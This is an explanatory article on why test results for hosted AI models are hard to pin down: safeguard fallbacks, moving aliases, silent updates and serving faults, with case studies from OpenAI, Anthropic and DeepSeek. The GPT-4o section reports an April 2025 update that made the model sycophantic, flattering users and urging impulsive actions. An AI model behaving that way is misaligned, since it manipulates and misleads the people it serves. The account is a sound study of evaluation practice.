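# Measuring AI models that change: versions, nondeterminism and unannounced updates

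## What is tested when a hosted AI model is tested

A hosted AI model runs on a company's own computers, and other people use it over the internet. Most of the strongest models reach the public this way. Users send text and get text back, but never hold a copy of the model. Outside testers, such as academic researchers, government institutes and evaluation companies, mostly have the same access. They send the model a set of prompts, score the responses and publish a result under the model's name. Readers then take the result as a fact about that model, and a regulator may want to base a decision on it.

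Testing a hosted AI model is harder than it sounds for two reasons. The provider can change the system behind a model's name after the test, sometimes without telling anyone. The same prompt can also get different answers even when nobody has changed anything. Both problems are easier to understand once it is clear that the tester is connecting to a system that includes much more than the model itself.

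In the narrow sense, a language model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a comma. Given the tokens so far, the weights determine a score for every possible next token. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and they sometimes test one checkpoint and release a later one.

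### One set of weights, two products

On November 9, 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mythos also has safeguards, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes as more permissive.

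The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a question to Fable, another model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most of the company's applications flagged cybersecurity questions go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Customers who connect their own software through the API (application programming interface) have to set up this fallback themselves.

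So a tester who asks Fable a hundred hacking questions may collect a mixture of Fable's answers, refusals and Opus's answers. Mythos would give a different mixture for the same questions. A reader could easily confuse the two models' scores in Anthropic's table. Most rows give Fable 5.2's score with safeguards on, but the rows for CVE Rediscovery (a cybersecurity test, 89.6%) and protein design (85.1%) give only Mythos 5.2's score. For one scientific research benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, the table gives both scores, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The gap is small, presumably because few of those tasks trigger a classifier. It isn't a guide to the gap in cybersecurity, where the classifiers are designed to flag requests.

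Which product to test depends on the risk being assessed. Testers should use Fable to learn what an ordinary customer can get. They should use Mythos, or preferably the weights without safeguards, to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

In the safety report for an earlier generation, Anthropic called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one model. Here, a configuration means everything that produces an answer: the weights, the serving stack that runs them, the system prompt, the settings, the safeguards and the harness.

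### The path of a request

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair a faulty program. The request starts in the harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and default settings. The harness may add instructions to the request, attach files, let the model run code and return the results to it. Test suites are harnesses, and so are the chat apps and coding tools that providers sell.

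The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text, is added to the request at this stage. The customer writes it when using an API, but in a chat app the provider writes it and can rewrite it at any time.

The harness then sends the package to an endpoint, the address at which one provider serves one named model, where safeguards apply. Anthropic notes that the checks in its chat app cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A classifier can also intervene partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, lists categories of refusal well beyond weapons and hacking, including help with building competing AI models and requests that the model write out its internal reasoning. Harmless work can trigger either of these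 two. A test of machine-learning skill, or one that asks for reasoning in a fixed format, could therefore trigger a classifier that has little to do with what the tester wanted to measure.

A router decides which model and which machines handle the request. Fallback to Opus is one kind of routing. A provider might also use a lighter model at peak hours, or different variants for different kinds of query (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Routing can be geographic too. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, global endpoints on Amazon's and Google's clouds send requests wherever there is capacity, while regional endpoints keep them in one area.

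The router is part of the serving stack, which also includes the hardware, compilers, numerical precision and software that runs the weights. Computers round their arithmetic, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on different machines, or when a request is processed alongside different requests from other users.

At last the weights produce a score z for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues give the usual formula, in which T is the temperature:

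P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The formula divides the scores by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so at that setting the software takes the most likely token. A token's logprob is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it at a temperature of 1. In the example, the logprobs are about −0.31 and −1.31, whatever temperature the tester chooses. Some endpoints return a few logprobs along with the text, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone.

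The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

Control over this path is very uneven, and so is the view of it:

| Part | Who can change it | What an outside tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tester, or the provider in its own apps | All of the tester's own harness, little of the provider's |
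| System prompt | The customer over an API, the provider in its own apps | The text the tester wrote |
| Safeguards | The provider | Refusals, sometimes with a category |
| Router | The provider or a cloud company | The name of the model that answered, if the provider reports it |
| Rest of the serving stack | The provider or a cloud company | Speed, and at some endpoints small movements in logprobs |
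| Weights | The developer, or anyone who hosts an open model | The model's identifier |
| Sampling settings | The tester within limits, the provider for the rest | The values the tester sent |

Testers can miss a fallback even when the API reports it. When a fallback happens inside Anthropic's API, the response names the model that answered and marks the point of handover. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute. Those turns carry no handover mark, because no classifier blocked anything, so a tester has to check the model field and the usage record to notice the switch. *Inspect*, the test harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model served each generation, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Switches are harder to spot in other harnesses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education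 company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic's coding tool logged switches away from Fable 5 in a separate event and left the answer text unmarked.

All of these signals come from the provider. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators assess a model once and then assume the API will keep serving it, while users have no practical way to verify that it does.

### What a model's name fixes

Providers offer some stability through the names they give their models. A snapshot is a version that a provider offers under a fixed, usually dated, identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*.

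You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether the name refers to an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an older alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such undated names are aliases.

In the same document, Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier. But it adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic must therefore mean something narrower by "configuration" than all the parts that produce an answer. A tester who records the exact snapshot has pinned the weights, assuming the provider keeps its promise, but not several of the other components in the table.

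The endpoint can also affect the result, since several companies may serve the same snapshot. *Inspect* has an option to retry a blocked request on another model, but it works only through Anthropic's own API. The harness ignores the option and prints a warning on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Two testers using the same snapshot and settings could therefore get an answer from Opus at one endpoint and a refusal at another.

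### Measuring the same thing twice

Measurement science has long dealt with problems like this, and three of its ideas apply well here. The most basic is the measurand, the quantity to be measured. Its definition can include only so much detail, and whatever it leaves open adds to the uncertainty of the result. NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, calls this added uncertainty "definitional uncertainty" in its glossary.

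A hosted model's score can depend heavily on how the tester handles questions that classifiers flag. In a hypothetical test of 100 cybersecurity questions, classifiers flag 30, and Fable 5.2 answers 60 of the other 70 correctly. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 60%. If the tester turns on fallback, which sends flagged questions to Opus, and Opus gets 15 of them right, the score is 75%. If the tester drops the flagged questions, the score is 86%. The three scores measure different things, although each is calculated correctly and Fable's weights are the same throughout. In *NIST AI 800-3*, the US standards agency NIST makes the related criticism that common ways of reporting benchmark results may conflate different notions of a system's performance.

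Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone measures again under the same conditions. The entry *repeatability condition of measurement* in the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) lists what must stay the same: the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. The repeats must also fall within a short period. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when conditions change, for instance when a different laboratory measures the same thing with different equipment.

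An outsider testing a hosted model can get little closer to repeatability than running the same prompts twice in ten minutes with the same harness and settings. Even then, the machines and the load from other users may differ between the two runs. A short gap helps mainly because it gives the provider less time to change something. Reproducibility is even harder to interpret. Suppose a second laboratory runs the test a month later, with its own harness, through a cloud company's endpoint, and gets a lower score. The cause could be the harness, the endpoint, a new classifier or chance. JCGM advises that a specification give the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as is practical, but an outside tester can do that only for their own side of the connection. Standard practice is not much help yet. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments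 on a draft guide until March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Three meanings of "the same model"

Someone who asks whether a deployed model is the same one a laboratory tested could be asking about its weights, its configuration or its behaviour.

Anyone with the weight files for two versions of a model could check in minutes whether the numbers in them are the same, but outsiders almost never have either file.

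A model's configuration includes the weights and everything around them, so two configurations can differ even when the weights are identical, as with Fable and Mythos. Only the provider has most of the records needed to tell whether two configurations are the same. In a large service, some part of the configuration probably changes quite often, so if test results applied only to the exact configuration tested, nearly all of them would be out of date soon after publication.

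Outsiders can directly investigate only whether the behaviour is the same, by sending prompts and comparing answers. Chauvin and colleagues define two APIs as equivalent only if they have the same distribution of responses for every prompt. No finite test could confirm that, and harmless changes would violate it. A regulator would more likely want an equivalence margin, the largest difference in a measured result at which two configurations still count as the same. With a margin of two percentage points on some test, a new snapshot with entirely different weights might count as the same.

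The margin applies only to the measured result. The published Terminal-Bench-Science scores of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ by 0.7 points, so the two would count as the same model under a two-point margin, even though Anthropic lets anyone use one and requires organisations to apply for the other.

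## Model updates under an unchanged name

A user can get a different model without changing anything. The provider may move an alias to a newer snapshot, update the model in its chat app, or retire a model and redirect requests for it to a successor. The user's software or chat window keeps working, but the answers come from new weights.

Aliases can move every few weeks. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced it on May 28, 2026 and moved it to new snapshots on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Google has aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version of a model, according to Google Cloud's migration guide. An alias can also point to an older snapshot. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed gpt-4o as an alias for the August 2024 snapshot, even though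 OpenAI also offered one from November 2024.

People who use chat apps have less control over model updates and sometimes aren't told about them. In May 2025 Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app did not signal the change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed older models from consumer accounts without advance notice, according to the software developer Willison (2025). Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

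Many of these updates are public knowledge. A change to the configuration behind an unchanged name is silent only if the provider does not tell users about it. The Chinese company DeepSeek announces most of its updates but has often made them under the same name. According to the dates in its *Change Log*, DeepSeek changed the model behind the name deepseek-chat eleven times between May 2024 and April 2026. One of those updates, in March 2025, raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 39.6 to 59.4. A published score for deepseek-chat therefore means little without the date of the test.

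### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of a model changing over time dates from July 2023, when many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by sending each snapshot the same prompts through the API, at a temperature of 0.1 and with the default system prompt.

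The result that drew most attention concerned prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In the revised version it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The snapshots were the same both times, but the researchers had changed the questions. The first version used 500 primes, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%, and one that called every number composite (not prime) would have scored zero. The revision added 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that gave the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

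The June snapshot called almost every number in the revised test composite, including 499 of the 500 composite numbers and 488 of the 500 primes. It recognised the other 12 primes, or 2.4%, the same figure as in the first version.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had pointed out the problem with the first version. In their own test on 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at telling primes from composites.

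The March snapshot looks better in the revised results. If it again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84% overall. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites in the range. About 95% of those have a prime factor below 30, and many are even. The March snapshot probably identified the easy ones and guessed at the rest.

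The two snapshots also differed in how they answered. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the finding that the June snapshot left out the steps, but doubted that this mattered much. They observed that even in March the model would list the possible divisors and then write that none worked, without doing any division.

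That objection is less convincing for another test in the revised paper. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The researchers asked 500 times how many happy numbers there were in a short interval. When they requested steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. When they didn't, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The written steps must have improved accuracy in March, and in June GPT-4 mostly left them out.

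Narayanan and Kapoor's broader criticism was that the paper showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. A model can have a capability and still not use it in response to a particular prompt. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat. Developers then regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper and brings out some capabilities while suppressing others. So a model's capabilities should stay fairly stable while its behaviour can change a lot.

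The first version of the paper tested whether GPT-4's code ran exactly as delivered, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it hadn't tested whether the code was correct. The revised version added that test. The June snapshot had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, so it no longer ran as delivered, but the code inside was correct more often than before.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 | What changed |
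|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct | No steps, and "composite" for nearly every number |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct | No steps |
| Code as delivered | 52% passed | 10% passed | Formatting marks around the code |
| Code with other text removed | 52% passed | 70% passed | Better code |
| Opinion survey | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered | More refusals |
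| Sensitive questions | 21% answered | 5% answered | More refusals |
| The same with a jailbreak | 78% answered | 31% answered | More resistance to a prompt designed to defeat refusals |
| Research questions in a harness | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct | The March snapshot often used a format that the harness could not read |
| US medical exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct | A different answer to 12.2% of questions |

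Capability matters most to someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker, since an attacker can try other prompts. A company whose software sends one fixed prompt depends on the model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this, writing that users would find little comfort in hearing that an ability still exists but needs a new prompt.

The line between the two has also become harder to draw. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash with the same architecture and size as before. DeepSeek said it had redone only the post-training, the stages that come after pre-training. The new version's benchmark scores far exceeded those of the preview of V4 Pro, a much larger model. DeepSeek did not explain how the new fine-tuning differed, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Test scores alone can't show whether the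 training added capabilities or brought out a great deal that was already there.

In the 2023 study, the medical exam score fell by only about four points from March to June, although 12.2% of the answers changed. The June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, so an overall score can hide much of a change. The researchers also checked how much of the change could be due to chance. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed from March to June. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness could explain only a small part of the 27%.

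The study shows how much could change overnight for someone using an alias that moved from one snapshot to the other. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything secretly, since both snapshots had public dates and were available when the researchers tested them. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse overall. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether it had.

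### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nearly two years later, OpenAI did make an important update to ChatGPT without announcing it to users. It had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the following year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. In late April 2025, an update made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

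OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

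OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

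The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

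Two testers who used ChatGPT, one on April 23 and the other on April 26, would both have recorded "GPT-4o" but tested different weights. A tester on the following Monday morning could have got the new weights with the new system prompt. During the rollout, the rollback and the A/B test, two people could have used different models at the same moment. Someone who tested the API snapshot from August or November 2024 would probably have missed the problem.

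Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the cause, but its account of the testing is credible because it is embarrassing to the company. OpenAI had far more access than any outside tester, ran many evaluations, and still released a change that became obvious within days. Retesting an updated model helps only if the tests cover what changed.

### DeepSeek's redirected models

On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and announced in the launch notice that it was phasing out the larger V4 Pro. API users had four days to prepare. From 04:00 UTC on September 14, all requests for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at its lower prices (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026) reproduces a customer's copy of an email in which DeepSeek described the new model as better "across all key metrics".

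DeepSeek cancelled the planned redirection of V4 Pro "in response to user demand", as it wrote in its change log, and kept the model available at the same price. The cloud company Yotta Labs reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) that the cancellation came before the deadline.

DeepSeek's own results suggest why some customers might have objected. V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (90.6 against 87.9), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields (36.8 against 42.7 without tools). A customer who relied on V4 Pro for difficult factual questions would probably have got a worse model under the same name, even if it was better for most others.

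DeepSeek did go ahead with a similar redirection of V4 Flash. It retired that model on September 10 and temporarily routed its old name to V4.1 Flash. The name deepseek-v4-flash has therefore led to several sets of weights in 2026:

| From | Model behind deepseek-v4-flash | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | V4 Flash preview | – | – |
| July 31 | V4 Flash official release, with new post-training | 7.0 | 37.8 |
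| September 10 | V4.1 Flash, with a new architecture | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| October 17 | Presumably V4.1 Flash 1017, with new weights | 42.3 | 42.6 |

The last row is an inference, because DeepSeek announced the October update for the name deepseek-flash. The update should also apply to the old name if both names still lead to the same model. The scores are DeepSeek's own, and some of the last increase on Terminal-Bench could come from the harness. DeepSeek used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for the October score and named no harness for the September one. But the big jump in September looks real, because Yotta Labs cites independent results from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which V4.1 Flash scored 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and V4 Flash scored 12%. Both scored 39% on Humanity's Last Exam.

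The October update is an unusually clear example of an update that changed only the weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the open-source vLLM software, lists the same architecture, settings file and tokenizer for both checkpoints. DeepSeek published the two sets of weights under separate names, so anyone who hosts the model can choose between them, but customers of DeepSeek's API were switched to the new set.

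The same model name can also redirect to different models on different hosts. The cloud service CloudBase (2026) told customers using V4 Flash, which it was retiring, to switch to the July 31 version by September 27 or be switched automatically. By then, DeepSeek had redirected V4 Flash calls on its own service to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek's announcements weren't always easy to find either. On August 12, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found a new version of V4 Pro on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers, but no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. The company's change log dates the release to August 13, and time zones may partly explain the gap.

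### Two versions of GPT-5.6 at once

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. On August 6 it put new versions of two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where they replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions, so two different models named "GPT-5.6 Sol" were in use at the same time. OpenAI's safety report for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the versions by month and states that the August models do not replace the July ones.

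Developers could use both kinds through the API, presumably under different names. On the day of the ChatGPT update, OpenAI switched chat-latest to the new ChatGPT model but recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for serious use. That advice suggests that gpt-5.6-sol still referred to the July version. If so, an API test of gpt-5.6-sol would have been weak evidence of how the model in ChatGPT behaved, even though both were called Sol.

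OpenAI repeated many of its tests for the August models, but not all of them:

| Area | What OpenAI did for the August versions |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, mental health, jailbreaks, medical answers, factual errors | Tested the new versions |
| Biology and chemistry | Ran six of seven evaluations |
| Cybersecurity | Tested near-final checkpoints and applied the results to the release |
| AI self-improvement | Ran no evaluations, citing similar capabilities to the July version |

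The biology evaluation that OpenAI skipped was one of three for its most serious risk level, "Critical". Under OpenAI's rules, a majority of the three results decides, and the new Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so the third couldn't have changed the decision. Skipping it makes sense for deciding which safeguards to apply, but it leaves outsiders without a new score to compare with July's.

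Where OpenAI gives scores for both versions of Sol, most differences are small. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, the July version scored 7.6% and the August version 5.3%. The share of acceptable responses to dual-use biology prompts rose from 91.1% to 94.5%. The clearest decline was relative to the outgoing ChatGPT model, the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of that model's responses were acceptable, compared with 90.1% of the new Sol's, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new Sol with real users, so it released the model and promised to keep monitoring.

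The report also gives separate scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant: the original and its May and June updates. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable responses rose from 60.4% to 79.7% with the May update and 82.7% with the June update. On those about hate, it was 100% for the first two versions and 96.5% for the third. A single safety score for "GPT-5.5 Instant" could have been badly out of date within weeks.

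Readers can't safely fill such gaps by comparing one safety report with another. OpenAI warns that comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. It also changes its datasets, policies and automatic graders over time. If an older model's score differs between two reports, the cause could be new weights or a new way of grading the same answers.

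### What providers promise

Snapshots protect users from most of these surprises, but only while they last. The three largest American providers have different rules:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | A new identifier for each new version | Numbered stable versions, such as gemini-1.5-pro-002 in 2024 |
| Names that can move | Aliases such as chat-latest | Short aliases for models older than 4.6 | Aliases for the latest stable model |
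| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Shutdown dates for individual models |
| Requests after retirement | Rejected | Fail with an error | Fail with an error |

OpenAI's deprecation policy sets its notice periods but allows faster retirement for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI will shut down the dated GPT-5 snapshot in the table on December 11, 2026, exactly six months after announcing the shutdown. In some cases, developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model longer.

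In an older page, *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model and guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year from launch. In the current page, *Model deprecations*, it promises 60 days' notice, although it still gives most current models a tentative retirement date at least a year after release. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. It shut the model down on November 30, when the dated snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 both stopped working. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model may remain available on one platform after it has been retired on another.

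Google's "-latest" names can switch to a new model on the day it is released. This happened on September 24, 2024, with version 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, according to a copy of Google's release notes. Experimental models had even weaker guarantees. In its documentation from early 2025, Google warned that it could swap one for another "without prior notice".

For testing, an error from a retired model's name is much better than a redirection to another model. The error breaks the customer's software, but it also shows that the tested model is gone. DeepSeek's redirected requests kept returning answers, and a tester who didn't read the announcements could have recorded them under the old name. But retirement also prevents anyone outside the company from repeating old tests. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving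 the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models public again at some point.

Researchers who monitored a set of OpenAI's endpoints found no changes in them, which is some outside evidence that providers keep snapshots stable. But results can change even when a model's weights don't. Anthropic has altered prompts and default settings in Claude Code without changing the model. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-processing bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The models kept the same names, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

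## Changes to serving, settings and prompts while the weights stay the same

Anthropic's Claude got noticeably worse at least twice while its weights stayed the same, and Anthropic published a detailed report each time. In 2025 the causes were in the serving stack, and in 2026 they were in Claude Code. System prompts, safeguards and the choice of host can also greatly change a model's answers.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

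In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated faults that had overlapped, and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

One was a routing error that sent short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, and users got worse answers. The error began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

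An outside tester would have struggled to notice the misrouting. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally scored 80% on a test of 500 questions, but only 60% on the wrong servers. The misrouting would have lowered the score by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. The standard error on such a test is about 1.8 points, so even the larger drop might have looked like chance variation.

However, some users got a run of bad answers while others got none, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request in a conversation went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

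On August 25, Anthropic introduced another fault when it misconfigured the servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips) behind its own API. This corrupted some responses by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Chinese or Thai characters in the answer to an English question.

The last fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Before choosing a token, Claude's serving software narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and on TPUs it used a fast, approximate method to do this. Because of the compiler bug, the method sometimes returned the wrong tokens and could drop the most probable one, as the incident-management company Rootly explains. According to Anthropic, the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on apparently irrelevant things, such as whether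 debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* give the dates:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, worse from August 29 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
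| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests | August 26 to September 5 |

Anthropic later added that the compiler bug had also affected Opus 3.

The effects depended heavily on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Each cloud presumably had its own routing and mixture of machines. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs, and a bug in the TPU compiler can't affect requests that run on the other two. The corrupted output came from servers for Anthropic's own API. So two testers could have used the same Sonnet 4 snapshot on the same day through different companies, and only one of them would have been exposed to all of these problems.

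Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* reproduces the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer misses errors that the model corrects along the way, though these may still annoy a user who is watching. The company also said that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults hard to reproduce.

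Many users suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied it, saying, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The denial is believable because inserting Thai characters into responses or sending short requests to servers built for long ones would be an unlikely way to save money. Anthropic also published code that reproduces the compiler bug, so outsiders could check that part of the story, but they must rely on the company's own figures for how many requests each fault affected.

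### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, this time from users of Claude Code. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the harness.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and longer thinking generally gives better results. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Claude Code showed a message explaining the change, but most users kept whatever default they were given. Users disagreed about the trade-off, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

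The next change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

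On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

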